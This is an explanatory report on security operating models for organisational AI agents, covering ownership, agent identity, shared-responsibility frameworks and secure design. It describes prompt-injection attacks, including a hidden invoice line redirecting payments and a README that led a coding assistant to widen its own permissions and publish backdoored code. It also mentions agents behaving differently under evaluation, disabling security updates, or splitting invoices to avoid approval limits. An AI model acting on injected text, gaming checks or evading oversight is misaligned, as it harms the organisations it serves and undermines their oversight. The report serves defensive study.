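# Security operating models for AI: ownership, agent identity, monitoring and secure design in organisations that use AI

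## What a security operating model for AI is, and why existing practice needs changing

A security operating model for AI is an organisation's standing division of roles, processes, tools and decision rights for protecting its AI systems and limiting the harm they can do. Written or unwritten, it settles who secures each system, how engineers build it, what it may do, who monitors it and who acts when it fails. The subject has grown along with AI agents, which are software in which a model chooses and carries out steps towards a goal through tools, with limited human supervision. An agent can send an email or change a record in error before anyone notices, whereas a person still has to act on a chatbot's wrong answer before it has such an effect.

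It helps to distinguish AI governance from AI security, though the two often go under one name. Governance covers who decides which uses of AI an organisation allows and who answers for the results. Security protects AI systems from attack and limits the harm that people or faults can cause through them. For example, deciding whether software may prepare a company's payments is governance, while stopping a forged email from redirecting one of those payments is security. The operating model connects the two, because a rule about payments has no effect until someone builds it into the payment system.

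How well AI defends a company against cyberattacks is also a separate subject, but agents used for defence still need securing like any other agent, and perhaps more carefully. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a concept paper from the US standards agency NIST, lists them as a separate use case, with a higher risk because security data is so sensitive. Many organisations now give agents work such as sorting security alerts. *AI Agents and Identity Security* (Thiemann, 2026) reports a survey of 400 IT and security professionals in North America, which found 58% using, piloting or planning agents in their security operations.

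Since an executive order of 29 September 2026, US federal agencies have mostly used "Super Intelligence", or SI, in place of "AI", though Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, found both terms on federal websites. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) explains that the new term has, for now, the same legal meaning as the old one, and that agencies need not alter earlier documents. AI remains the usual term elsewhere, and readers can take "SI" in new NIST publications to mean AI.

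### How a security programme works without AI

When a manufacturing company hires a clerk to handle suppliers' invoices, it creates an account for the clerk on the first day. The company's identity and access management (IAM) systems establish who or what is asking for access (authentication) and decide what that person or program may do (authorisation). The clerk's account can enter an invoice and draft a payment, but only a manager's account can release the money. Security staff call this least privilege, meaning that an identity gets only the access its present task needs. When the clerk changes jobs or leaves, the company alters or closes the account, and every few months managers review who has access to what.

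A program that copies invoices into an archive overnight signs in with a non-human identity, such as a service account or an API key (a secret string that a program presents in place of a password). The use of such identities was already growing. In a 2026 survey by the SANS Institute, a security training body, 76% of organisations reported an increase, according to ITPro's *Agent identity governance can't keeping up with adoption rates*.

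The finance software goes through secure development before anyone relies on it. Engineers work out how an attacker might abuse it, review one another's code, look for known flaws in outside components and test the result. Once in use, the software logs who signed in, which records they opened and what they changed. These machine-made records, or telemetry, go to a central store that can be searched by the security operations centre (SOC), the team that watches telemetry, investigates alerts and starts the response.

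Suppose someone signs in to the clerk's account from another country at three in the morning and drafts forty payments. A detection rule raises an alert, and an analyst reviews it and calls in the incident responders. They disable the account, hold the payments, find out how the intruder got in, close that route and restore whatever the intruder changed. Auditors check, on a schedule and after incidents, whether the company followed its policies, and they draw much of their evidence from the same logs.

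Existing security practice relies on the usually unstated assumptions that software behaves in use as it did in testing, that a document is only read and cannot give orders, and that an account represents one person or one fixed program and lasts long enough for someone to review it.

### The invoice agent and the assumptions it upsets

Now suppose the company gives most of the clerk's work to an AI agent. The agent reads emails from suppliers, takes the amount and bank details from the attached invoice, checks them against the purchase order and prepares a payment. An employee then releases it. Buyers in several departments can also ask the agent about the status of an order.

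To do this, the agent needs access to the mail system, the purchasing database and the payment system. It often gets this through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects models to external tools and data. Each tool comes with a written description. The model reads the descriptions, picks a tool and fills in the details of the call, and the result comes back as more text for the model to read. Booth and colleagues note that MCP relies on existing identity standards, chiefly OAuth, to authorise these calls. Under OAuth, a server issues a token that grants access without handing over a password.

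Conventional finance software does the same thing each time it processes the same invoice under the same conditions, but the agent may not. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), co-written with five other agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, attributes this variation to chance in the model's output, differences in the text given to the model and changes in its surroundings. A passed test therefore shows that the agent can handle a case properly, but not that it always will. An investigator who replays a bad payment may not see the same behaviour. The agencies add that agents may behave differently during evaluation, which weakens testing further.

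Unpredictability also makes least privilege harder to apply. The clerk's permissions followed from a job description. Booth and colleagues ask how to set the minimum permissions for an agent whose necessary actions "might not be fully predictable when deployed", and leave the question open.

The most serious break is that language models do not reliably separate instructions from data. A model receives its operator's instructions, the user's request and any retrieved document as one run of text. Developers train models to give the operator's instructions more weight, but training does not guarantee that they will. In prompt injection, an attacker exploits this weakness by supplying text that makes the model follow the attacker's instructions. The attacker may type the text in directly or, in indirect prompt injection, hide it in material the model will read. For example, an attacker might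 only need to write, in white text on a white page, that the supplier's bank has changed and that the invoice agent should update the record before it prepares the payment. Conventional software had a similar problem when attackers typed database commands into web forms. Programmers largely solved it by sending the command and the data separately, but language models have no equally dependable way to keep instructions and data apart.

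Srinivasan and Rao (2026), writing for the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry body with more than 45 partner organisations, describe a case of this in the coding assistant Kilo Code. An attacker puts instructions in a README file, the plain-text introduction that accompanies most software projects. The assistant reads the file during routine analysis and edits its own settings to allow commands it could not run before. Then, without asking the user, it commits and publishes code containing a backdoor. Code scanners have nothing to detect because the harmful instructions are ordinary prose. Srinivasan and Rao also cite researchers who found 30 vulnerabilities across every major AI coding environment they tested.

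MCP increases the exposure because the model also reads tool descriptions and tool results. Controls on MCP don't close every route. Srinivasan and Rao point out that the protocol governs only tool calls, so an add-on that carries its own script can bypass it.

An agent may serve many people at once. The invoice agent can read every supplier contract because its work requires it, while a buyer in one department is allowed to see only that department's. If the buyer asks why a delivery costs so much, the agent could draw on a contract the buyer has no right to open. An ordinary web application also reaches its database through a single account, but fixed code determines which rows each user sees. With an agent, the model may determine what goes into the answer unless engineers add a check outside the model. Booth and colleagues raise a harder version of the problem, in which an agent may combine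 records from several sources into something more sensitive than any of them, and someone has to decide whether the user may see the combination.

Agents can also start and finish within minutes. Some create sub-agents for part of a task, and these may finish before anyone knows they existed. A quarterly access review will miss an agent that ran for only four minutes between reviews. Cloud computing has dealt with short-lived programs for years, and standards exist for giving them identities automatically, so this is perhaps the least novel of the difficulties. How much of an agent's identity should last beyond the task is less settled, and is another of the questions that Booth and colleagues put to industry.

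Agents also often get access by accident. Srinivasan and Rao observe that in practice agents inherit whatever access the user who launched them had, "which is often ...". An employee who installs a personal agent on a work laptop may therefore give it corporate permissions that no administrator considered. Security teams may also not expect that some common model file formats run code as soon as a program loads them. In 2025 attackers used deliberately corrupted files of this kind to get malicious models past a scanner on Hugging Face, a large public repository.

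### What does not change

An AI system still runs on servers, communicates over networks and stores secrets that people can steal. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners say that "AI systems are fundamentally IT systems" and that organisations should secure them within their existing frameworks. The controls the agencies want in place before an organisation introduces agents are almost all general IT security measures: strong authentication, least privilege, credentials that expire when the job ends, safe handling of outside components and a rehearsed incident plan.

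Their imagined procurement agent, which is similar to the invoice agent, shows why. A company gives the agent broad access to finance systems, email and contracts, and checks its permissions only at the start. An attacker compromises a minor tool the agent uses, inherits the agent's access, changes contracts and approves payments. The logs look normal because a trusted identity did everything. An auditor twenty years ago would have recognised the excessive permissions and the missing review.

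In August 2025, Srinivasan and Rao recount, attackers stole the tokens that connected Drift, an AI chatbot for sales teams, to its customers' Salesforce accounts, where companies keep records of their own customers. Over ten days they queried the data of more than 700 organisations, without having to deceive a model. The tokens had no expiry date, nobody rotated them, and nothing limited their scope. If the companies involved had applied long-established rules for non-human identities, they would have cut the damage considerably. They might still not have detected the theft, because the attackers' queries looked just like Drift's usual ones.

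The guidance also advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. The invoice agent is hard to fit within that limit, even with an employee releasing the money. This advice is based on the agencies' expert judgement. The scenarios are hypothetical, and the document contains no measurements of how well its controls work.

### Extending existing controls, or treating agents as a new category

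Security specialists disagree about whether AI needs a separate security programme. Some argue that AI is software and that organisations should extend their existing controls to cover it. A separate programme would need its own staff, tools and records, and an attack that moves from an email to an agent to a database can cross the boundary between the two teams. The six agencies argue that the distinction between AI and non-AI risks is disappearing as companies build AI into ordinary processes.

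The other camp thinks agents differ enough from people and from earlier programs to need controls of their own. In TechTarget's *Identity security for AI agents*, Todd Thiemann, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, argues that earlier non-human identities mostly gave the same output for the same input and could not make decisions, whereas agents take whatever steps they need within some guardrails. Woollacott's *Identity security is more important than ever* quotes a firm that similarly argues agents need their own category of identity because they fall somewhere between machines and humans.

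Omdia's survey found that a slight majority of identity leaders agree that agents are a distinct category, though Thiemann's article gives no exact percentage. The survey appears to be the January 2026 one used in Thiemann's longer study. BeyondTrust, which sells identity products, commissioned that study. The finding is decent evidence of how North American practitioners classify agents, but it cannot show that separate controls work better.

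The respondents' other answers also do not suggest that existing practice should be replaced entirely. Respondents could choose more than one kind of product as best for managing agents: 39% picked a separate tool for agent identity, 49% a general identity platform and 56% a data security platform that covers agents' identities. Only 11% named the lack of distinct agent identities among the risks that worried them most.

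In a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, only 18% of respondents were highly confident that their present IAM systems could manage agents' identities. Nearly half of organisations were extending their human IAM models to agents, which the association believes leads to ill-fitting privileges and unclear accountability. The survey also found that 44% used or planned to use static API keys for agents, which is poor practice for any program. These problems come partly from applying rules for people to software and partly from neglecting the rules software already has. The survey is therefore limited evidence for the second camp, because it doesn't prove that the existing rules for software would fail if companies followed them.

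The two sides disagree less when they consider a single decision. The payment system checks whether the invoice agent's account has permission to prepare a payment, which it does. If a hidden line in an invoice has misled the agent, the account still passes this check and the payment is wrong. Those who want new controls conclude that the check should also cover the task, the person the agent is acting for and perhaps the source of the bank details. Defenders of existing practice can reply that fraudsters have long deceived clerks in the same way, and that finance departments responded by having a second person approve payments and by phoning suppliers about new bank details. Those safeguards still work with an agent, but they were designed for the pace of a clerk. The agencies themselves warn that agents can act too fast for people to monitor and that governance designed for people does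 not always suit agents.

So those who want to extend existing practice have the better case on the overall programme, and their critics have a good case on identity and access decisions. Official guidance has been moving towards that combination. The six agencies insist on existing frameworks, but they also want developers to build each agent as a distinct principal, an identity that has its own cryptographic keys and whose authority a request can carry. NIST received more than 600 responses to its concept paper and published ten design principles on 27 October 2026. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, every agent is an accountable identity under these principles, distinct from the people and systems it works for, while the wider project builds on identity standards that organisations already know. NIST acknowledges that standards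 and technology do not yet fully meet every principle.

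## Assigning an owner to every AI system and every security duty

Giving an agent its own identity lets a company trace an action to that agent, but a person or an organisation still has to answer for the action. The invoice agent has many possible owners. One company trained its model, and another runs the cloud platform that hosts it. The payment system's supplier wrote the connector the agent uses to draft payments, in-house developers wrote the agent's instructions, and the finance department decides which invoices it handles. If a hidden line in an invoice redirects a payment, each of them can plausibly blame another.

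Companies can avoid much of this by assigning owners beforehand. It helps to distinguish "accountable" from "responsible", which people often use interchangeably. The accountable party answers for a result and has the final say over it, while the responsible party does the work. For example, an outside firm may be responsible for testing the invoice agent, while the company's head of finance systems is accountable for making sure the tests happen and someone acts on the results.

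### From components to named owners

The work begins with a list of the system's components, including any that a supplier runs. For the invoice agent, these are the model, the platform that runs it, the agent's code and instructions, the connectors to the mail, purchasing and payment systems, the data it reads and the payment process around it. Some companies struggle with this step because they do not know which AI systems they have. Deloitte's *State of AI in the Enterprise* (2026) describes an AI leader who discovered no clear inventory of the tools and models in use.

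Each component then needs a list of duties. Someone has to approve the payment connector, look after its credentials, install its updates, restrict what the agent can do through it and review its logs. Each duty should be specific enough for an outside auditor to check whether it has been done, such as "remove the connector's permission to release payments" rather than "secure the connector".

Every duty has one accountable party. The accountable party for a supplier's duties is a company, and the contract has to specify this. Inside the organisation, it is a named person or, better, a post, because a post still exists after its holder resigns. The agent registry can then list each agent's owner.

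Some risk remains after everyone has done their duty, and the company should record who accepts it. A forged bank account may still get past the agent's checks and the employee who releases the payment. Someone who would bear the loss and could pay for a better control should accept that risk, so the finance director is a better choice than a developer. A useful record includes the risk, the reasons for accepting it, any limit on the sums involved and the date the acceptance expires.

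The last decision is who may switch the system off. The Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026) gives a five-tier example. Software corrects the agent after a minor breach of a threshold. Operations staff redirect it within five minutes if it approaches a boundary, and senior operations staff pause it within a minute if it breaks a policy. An incident commander halts it within ten seconds after a safety violation. The security chief or another executive orders an emergency shutdown in the most serious cases.

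The ten-second limit is hard to take literally, because nobody can phone a commander, explain the problem and get a decision that fast. In practice, software would have to stop the agent under conditions the commander had approved in advance. It also seems sensible to let more people stop an agent than restart it. If any analyst on duty can halt the invoice agent, a mistake would at worst delay some payments to suppliers. A system that hospital staff rely on would need a different rule.

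ISACA (2026), a professional association for IT audit and governance, polled more than 3,400 people in audit, security, privacy and related jobs. Of these, 56% did not know how quickly their organisation could halt an AI system after a security incident, 32% thought it could do so within an hour and 7% thought it would take longer. According to KBI.Media's *AI Adoption Outpaces Governance and ROI, ISACA Research Find*, 39% did not know whether a documented process for shutting down or overriding AI existed. Some respondents may have jobs in which they would never learn the answer, so the figures do not show how many organisations lack a process. They do suggest that many people who might have to help in an emergency have not heard of one.

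### The Shared Responsibility Framework

Cloud computing companies have long split security duties with their customers. Roughly, the provider secures the data centre and the customer secures what it puts there. The Coalition for Secure AI extends that idea to AI in a framework approved by its governing board on 26 May 2026. The framework has five layers, whereas earlier ones for AI had three.

The top layer, AI Business and Usage, covers policy, regulation, training and risk decisions. AI Information covers both data, including what agents may read and keep, and employees' use of unapproved AI tools. AI Application covers the software around the model, including its input checks, access controls and means of human override. AI Platform covers the computers and services that run the model. The AI Model Provider layer covers how a developer trains, tests and documents the model.

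The coalition then defines eight roles. AI system users and governance staff work in the business layer, and data providers work in the information layer. Application developers work in the application layer, while suppliers of agent platforms and frameworks have duties in both the application and platform layers. Platform providers and the operators who serve models to applications also work in the platform layer, and model providers are the only role in the last layer. One organisation may hold several roles. For example, the manufacturer with the invoice agent uses and governs the system, supplies some of its data and develops the application.

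The coalition says, "There should be exactly one accountable party per activity", so that duties do not overlap. Requirements pass down from the business layer. For example, if the finance department requires two people to approve large payments, the application must enforce that rule and the platform must provide a way to tell the two people apart.

The customer's share of security duties depends on whether it buys a finished AI application (software as a service), a platform on which to build its own, or only computing infrastructure. The coalition divides the customer's duties as follows.

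| Layer | Finished application | Platform | Infrastructure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business and usage | Policies, acceptable use, user training | All governance, compliance and training | All of it |
| Information | Data classification, privacy policies | Data governance, privacy controls, training data | All of it |
| Application | Configuration, business rules, workflow | Design, safety systems, secure integration | All of it |
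| Platform | Usage limits, choice of model if offered | Choice of model, fine-tuning, integration | Operating system, model serving, guardrails, monitoring |
| Model | None | Evaluating models, choosing a supplier | Procurement, licensing, deployment, safety |

A company that buys a finished invoice-processing service still has to decide which invoices the service may see and what it may do with them. If the company builds its own invoice-processing agent on a platform, it also becomes the application developer and has to design the safeguards. If it runs a downloaded model on rented servers, no supplier provides guardrails. On dedicated agent platforms, the provider supplies the engine that coordinates the agent's steps and a way to interrupt the agent, while the customer defines the workflow, chooses the tools and decides when a person must step in.

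Accountability also depends on how autonomous the system is. The coalition uses a scale from L0, where the system only provides information, to L5, where it makes decisions across several domains and people review them afterwards. At L0 and L1, the user or organisation is accountable for what the agent does, because a person starts every action. The application developer is accountable at L2, where people approve the agent's plans, and at L3, where they supervise it. At L4 and L5, the developer shares accountability with the agent platform's provider. The invoice agent is close to L2 as long as an employee releases each payment. If the company later lets small payments go out automatically, it should reclassify the agent and reconsider who owns what. The coalition recommends reviewing the classification every quarter for agents at L3 and above.

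The framework's timetable allows 30 days for listing systems, suppliers and gaps, another 90 for contracts, controls and exercises, and 12 months to make the arrangement routine. Contributors include Cisco, ServiceNow, Intel, Meta, Anthropic and IBM, which sell or develop much of the technology it covers and so have an interest in how it divides responsibilities. The framework is based on their expertise, and the coalition offers no data on whether organisations that adopt it have fewer incidents or resolve them faster.

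### A chatbot that leaks personal data

The coalition illustrates the framework with a customer-service chatbot connected to a database of personal data. An attacker uses prompt injection to get past the chatbot's guardrails and make it reveal people's details. If nobody has assigned the security duties, the model's developer blames the customer's configuration, the cloud provider blames the customer, and the application team blames the model.

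Under the framework, investigators can examine each layer in turn. The model provider is accountable for how susceptible the base model is to prompt injection and for documenting its known weaknesses in a model card, the description published with the model. Investigators would check whether the card warned of this kind of attack. The platform provider is accountable for keeping customers' processes separate from one another. If the attacker reached only this company's records, that separation probably worked.

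The application developer is accountable for the guardrails, input checks and data access controls. These are most likely the deciding factor in this case because, as the coalition says, they should have kept the chatbot away from personal data. Without access to those records, the chatbot could not have leaked them even if an injection succeeded.

The organisation that deployed the chatbot is accountable in the business and information layers. It had to classify the data, define what the chatbot could access and have an incident procedure ready. If it had marked the customer table as suitable for the chatbot, the developer may have built exactly what the organisation ordered. Each owner is responsible for repairing their own failed controls, so several owners may have to make repairs after one leak.

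The coalition also assigns an accountable party for each kind of text that enters a model. The customer is always accountable for users' input, and the model provider for built-in safety prompts. In a finished application, the application's developer is accountable for the rest. On a platform, the customer is accountable for the standing instructions and the agent platform's provider for the prompts used to plan steps and call tools, but accountability for retrieved documents is "shared".

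That entry matters for the invoice agent because retrieved documents are the usual route for indirect prompt injection. A company that builds the agent on a platform and copies the coalition's table would leave the agent's most dangerous input without a single owner. It would do better to name one itself, perhaps making the lead developer accountable for every check on incoming attachments.

### The Cloud Security Alliance's controls and its Agent Owner

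The Cloud Security Alliance starts from individual controls. *AI Controls Matrix v1.1* (Bregkou, 2026) describes its catalogue of 247 control objectives in 18 domains, including one on model security with 13 controls. The matrix divides the controls among five roles: the cloud provider, the model provider, the application provider, the customer and the "orchestrated service provider", which sits between model and application and combines models with other services. A company picks the controls that apply to its role and can then assess itself or a supplier with a 320-question questionnaire.

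The matrix includes everything in the alliance's older catalogue for cloud security, so a company that already uses that catalogue can build on it. Unlike the coalition, the alliance does not insist on one owner. Resilient Cyber's *Entering the AI Controls Matrix* notes that in the first version of the matrix, from 2025, some controls had a single owner and others were shared. The matrix is more useful than the coalition's framework for checking that no duty has been forgotten, but less useful for deciding who has each duty. A small company would probably find the coalition's five layers easier to start with.

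Cloud Security Alliance's *Agent Shared Security and Safety Responsibility Model (Agent 3SRM)* (2026), released on 22 June, explains that agents need more than the matrix because they act autonomously, pass work to sub-agents, keep memories and use tools that belong to other organisations. The model applies the matrix's allocation of controls to ten layers of an agent system. Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Agents* (2026) sets out those layers, from infrastructure and knowledge at the bottom, through the agent's execution, to governance and accountability at the top.

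It also introduces an Agent Owner, an entity that is ultimately accountable for everything the agent does and cannot delegate that accountability. This includes the actions of any chain of sub-agents. Suppose the invoice agent starts a sub-agent to read a scanned page, and the sub-agent misreads the bank details. The invoice agent's owner is accountable for the wrong payment, even if the sub-agent existed for only a few seconds.

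The coalition moves accountability towards developers and platform providers as an agent becomes more autonomous, while the alliance leaves it with the owner. The alliance's position fits better with how companies have fared in disputes with their customers. Air Canada had to pay a passenger $812.02 after its chatbot gave wrong information about bereavement fares, despite arguing that the chatbot was a separate entity. Coalition for Secure AI (2026) attributes the failure to nobody inside the airline being clearly responsible for what the chatbot could promise.

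The two positions are compatible if the owner is accountable to outsiders and recovers its losses from suppliers by contract. The coalition leaves penalties and liability to law and contracts, and advises organisations to get explicit clauses from the providers of L5 agents. Without such a clause, a company may have to pay for the damage even though its supplier is nominally accountable.

### Owners inside the organisation

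Most of the coalition's tables put the whole customer organisation in a single column, but the organisation still has to assign those duties to particular people, who may disagree about them. When ISACA asked who would be ultimately responsible if an AI system caused harm, 28% of respondents named the board or executives, 18% the chief information or technology officer and 13% the chief information security officer, while 20% did not know. HiddenLayer, which sells security for AI, found that 73% of organisations reported internal conflict over who owned AI security controls. Its sample was 250 IT and security leaders, according to NHI Mgmt Group's *Agentic AI breach risk is rising fast, but are controls keeping up?* Conflict may mean a brief argument or a lasting gap, so the percentage is only a rough guide to how often a duty has no owner.

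The security chief is an obvious but poor default owner for everything with "security" in its name. A security chief can set requirements, monitor the invoice agent and stop it, but does not run the finance department and should not decide how much payment fraud that department can tolerate. The AI or data chief knows the models and the data better, but their success often depends on how widely the company uses AI, which makes it awkward for them to decide whether a system is safe enough.

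The product team understands the agent's code and can change it, so it is the natural owner of guardrails and connectors. The identity team issues credentials to every other program and should do so for agents too. Legal staff interpret the law and put suppliers' duties into contracts. Auditors should own none of the controls, since they would otherwise be checking their own work. The manufacturer might divide the duties for its invoice agent like this:

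| Duty | Accountable | Does the work |
|---|---|---|
| Decide which invoices the agent handles and accept the remaining risk | Finance director | Accounts payable manager |
| Approve the model | AI or data chief | Model evaluation staff |
| Stop text in invoices from changing bank details | Product team lead | Developers |
| Issue and withdraw the agent's credentials | Head of identity | Identity engineers |
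| Monitor the agent and halt it | Security chief | Security operations centre |
| Put suppliers' duties into contracts | General counsel | Legal and purchasing staff |
| Check that the others do their part | Head of internal audit | Auditors |

### Central, federated and embedded arrangements

Companies also have to decide where in the organisation to place the people who do security work. In a central arrangement, one team writes the rules, reviews every AI system and runs the main controls. This makes good use of scarce specialists, and product teams know whom to call. But when the number of agents grows faster than the team, reviews take weeks, and employees who cannot wait connect agents without telling anyone. Central reviewers may also miss risks that are obvious to people who do the job, who know, for example, which suppliers often change their bank details.

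In an embedded arrangement, security specialists work in the product teams. They see design decisions while these are still easy to change, and they know how the system works. But they usually answer to a manager who wants to release the product on time. Teams may also log agents' actions in different ways, leaving the security operations centre to make sense of all of them. Few companies have enough specialists to put one in every team.

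In a federated arrangement, a central team provides the common rules, identity systems and logging, and each business unit owns its agents under those rules. This suits large organisations because local staff can decide most cases. It fails when the central team and the business unit each assume that the other has tested an agent. Local security leads may also hold the title on top of a full-time job, with no time for the work.

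The Coalition for Secure AI offers a template for a committee that could support the federated arrangement, with an executive sponsor and one lead for each layer. Deloitte also recommends bringing together IT, legal, compliance and business leaders. It says companies get significantly more business value when senior leaders actively shape AI governance than when they leave it to technical teams, but it gives no figures for this and does not compare security results. The choice between the three arrangements therefore rests on practitioners' judgement.

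The arrangement Microsoft describes for itself is closest to the federated one. Microsoft's *Empowering employees and protecting your organization through agent governance* says the company's IT organisation aims to let employees and teams create their own agents and to govern those agents properly. Microsoft's *Becoming a Frontier Firm* adds that employees are accountable and that their agents disappear when the employees leave. According to Technology Record's *Issue 40* (2026), Microsoft has an AI Center of Excellence, a Data Council and a team of responsible AI champions at the centre, all connected to a company-wide Responsible AI Council. Executive-sponsored committees also guide internal projects. Their job, according to the magazine, is to set decision rights and escalation paths and to oversee AI even after its release.

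By August 2026 Microsoft had hundreds of thousands of agents. Redmond Channel Partner's *Microsoft Puts Agent 365 to Work* (2026) reports that the company was using its Agent 365 product to build a central inventory of them and identify their owners. This suggests that a company can tell employees they are accountable for their agents and still lack a central record of who owns which. Microsoft sells Agent 365, so its accounts of using the product are also advertising. Microsoft's rule about departing employees suits a personal assistant better than the invoice agent. Suppliers depend on the invoice agent, so it should pass to a new owner when its current owner leaves.

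In a Deloitte survey conducted between August and September 2025, only 21% of leaders said that their company had a mature model for governing autonomous agents. The survey covered 3,235 leaders at director level or above in 24 countries, half from IT and half from other parts of the business, all at organisations that already used AI daily. 23% said that their company used agents at least moderately, and 74% expected it to do so within two years. When asked which AI risks concerned them most, 73% chose data privacy or security and 46% chose governance capabilities and oversight.

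The report does not give the question behind the 21% or define "mature", so respondents may have applied quite different standards. The survey is more than a year old, and Deloitte sells advice on the problem it describes. The survey is still reasonable evidence that, in late 2025, most leaders did not consider their arrangements complete.

### Owners who lack the power to act

Naming an owner achieves little if that person cannot enforce the rules. The best evidence of this problem is in Delinea's *2026 Identity Security Report* (2026). Delinea, which sells identity security products, commissioned the research company Censuswide to survey 2,001 IT decision-makers in seven countries, all using or piloting AI. In the report, 90% of organisations put pressure on security teams to loosen access controls for AI-driven automation, and about 20% describe the pressure as strong.

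The company's press release, *Delinea Report Finds 90% of Organizations Pressure Security Teams* (Ordman, 2026), leads with the first figure and leaves out the second. The difference matters because some pressure is normal wherever one team can delay another's work, and about 70% of respondents reported pressure that they did not call strong. More worryingly, fewer than a third said that their organisation consistently enforces security requirements when these conflict with business speed. A quarter said that it grants exceptions case by case, and another quarter that it temporarily disables controls or grants standing privileges, meaning access that stays in place whether or not a task needs it. In 11% of cases people bypass the controls through unapproved use.

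Delinea also quotes Gerald Auger, head of the training company Simply Cyber, as saying that temporarily disabled controls "will never be re-enabled". That is one practitioner's experience, but it is a good reason to put an expiry date on every exception.

Of the respondents, 73% agreed that standing access for agents and other non-human identities increases risk. Yet 74% considered it necessary to keep systems running, 68% said that security teams often accept it under operational pressure, and 59% said that they lacked a workable alternative. An owner in that position may know what is wrong but lack both the authority and the tools to correct it. Delinea sells such tools, so it benefits from findings that show a serious problem, but the answers fit the ordinary experience of security staff whose concerns conflict with release deadlines.

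Owners may also lack money and knowledge. More than 40% of the organisations in the HiddenLayer survey spent less than a tenth of their budget on AI security, although the right share surely depends on how much AI they use. In the Delinea survey, 80% could not always understand why a non-human identity had taken a privileged action, though that figure would include respondents who usually could. Still, the finance director who owns the invoice agent can rarely judge whether its model resists hidden instructions.

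Defenders of the single-owner rule can reply that these are failures to support an owner, and that naming several owners would not create a budget either. One named person at least has grounds to ask for money, refuse a release or escalate the decision. That works only if the company gives the owner those powers. An executive who overrules the security chief to launch the invoice agent sooner should sign for the added risk. The executive then has to consider the decision before signing, and the record shows who made it.

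The rule is harder to apply to prompt injection because the attack crosses layers. The attack on the invoice agent needs a susceptible model, an unscreened document, a connector with too much access and a payment process that lets the error through. Each owner may have met a reasonable standard even though the combination was unsafe. SiliconANGLE says that cloud computing divided responsibility by infrastructure layer, whereas agents distribute authority along a chain of models, platforms, clouds, partners and customers. It argues for shared accountability for the chain's decisions and outcomes.

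The coalition breaks its own rule in such cases. It assigns shared accountability for L4 and L5 agents, and it lists two accountable parties for the information, application and platform layers when it sets out what evidence each should produce. These exceptions may be realistic, since a developer and an agent platform's provider can each cause or prevent the same failure, but they also bring back the risk that each will wait for the other to act.

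A company can keep one owner for each duty and appoint another for the whole system, much as the alliance's Agent Owner answers for all of an agent's actions. For the invoice agent, this could be the finance director, who would make sure somebody tests the complete path from a supplier's email to a payment and could suspend the agent until the developers, the identity team and the suppliers had each fixed their part. The finance director would still need the security chief's advice and an accurate model card from the model provider to know when a suspension was justified.

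## Building security in before an AI system is released

The finance director can suspend the invoice agent after something goes wrong, but the damage it can do before then depends largely on choices engineers make before release. They decide how much protection the agent needs, work out how it could fail, choose a design, check the parts they did not make and test the result. Someone with the authority to block the release then decides whether the agent may handle real invoices.

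### Classifying the use

The classification determines how much effort the later steps deserve. *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026), from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), sorts agents by capability and risk. Capability ranges from answering simple questions to planning several steps and changing records. Risk depends mainly on how sensitive the agent's data and systems are. In the table, attestation means cryptographic evidence of which code, model or machine is running.

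| Capability | Risk | Example | Controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Answering common questions from public information | Registration, a narrowly limited account with short-lived credentials, basic logs |
| High | Low | Internal automation on low-impact data | Short-lived, limited tokens and detection of unusual access |
| Low | High | Read-only access to sensitive data | Attestation of the environment, credentials issued for one task at a time, strict separation of data |
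| High | High | Financial operations, system administration, personal data | Short-lived identities, delegation that names the user, narrower tokens for each step, rules that consider context, continuous re-evaluation, human approval |

The invoice agent belongs in the last row because payments are financial operations and CoSAI treats every agent at L3 or above on its autonomy scale as highly capable. Its example of L3 is an invoice-processing agent that plans several steps within one field and has someone review its work. CoSAI's responsibility framework puts the same agent nearer L2, but treating it as L3 is safer because the company may later give it more autonomy.

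CoSAI does not define where "low" ends and "high" begins, so two teams could classify the same agent differently. The matrix also does not account for how much text from strangers an agent reads, although prompt injection depends on it. A team could reasonably move an agent up a row if anyone on the internet can send it text.

The joint guidance led by the Australian Signals Directorate is stricter than the matrix because it limits agents to low-risk tasks. NSA (2026), the US signals intelligence agency, announced on 30 April that it was joining the release, and CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, announced the guidance on 1 May. A company that goes ahead with the invoice agent is departing from that advice and should record its reasons. It should also consider whether it needs an agent, since the guidance recommends looking at simpler ways to handle repetitive work. If most suppliers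 can send structured electronic invoices, ordinary software can process them without a model that an attacker could mislead.

### Modelling the threats

A threat model is a written account of what could go wrong, who or what could cause it and which control should prevent it. A team can start one for an agent by listing every text that reaches the model and who can write it. For a purchasing agent, for example, suppliers write emails and invoices, buyers type questions, and the makers of each connector write its tool description. The team then lists every action the agent's credentials allow, including those its instructions forbid. If a stranger's text could lead to an action that costs money, the team needs a control outside the model.

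The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend two public catalogues of attacks, MITRE ATLAS and the OWASP GenAI Security Project, but warn that such catalogues focus on language model weaknesses and may miss attacks specific to agents. They also recommend System-Theoretic Process Analysis, a method taught at MIT that starts with a possible loss and works back to the commands that could cause it. This suits the invoice agent because a payment can go wrong even when every component works as designed. Preparing a payment is safe if the bank details match a supplier record that has not changed for years, but much less safe if someone changed that record an hour ago.

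Some threats involve no attacker. The agencies give the example of an agent that must keep a system running and disables security updates to avoid restarts. An invoice agent judged by how many invoices it clears might split a large invoice so that each part stays below an approval limit.

### Turning the coalition's principles into requirements

CoSAI (2025) sets out three principles for agents that are secure by design. The agents should be human-governed and accountable, bounded and resilient, and transparent and verifiable. Terms like "resilient" are too general to test directly, so the team has to turn each principle into a specific requirement that it can test.

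According to CoSAI, human governance means setting limits on the agent's authority and intervening at the points that matter, without approving every action. For the invoice agent, the requirement could be that only an employee can release a payment and that the analyst on duty can halt the agent within a minute. A tester signs in with the agent's credentials and tries to release a payment, which the payment system should refuse. The tester then runs an unannounced drill and times how long the analyst takes to halt the agent.

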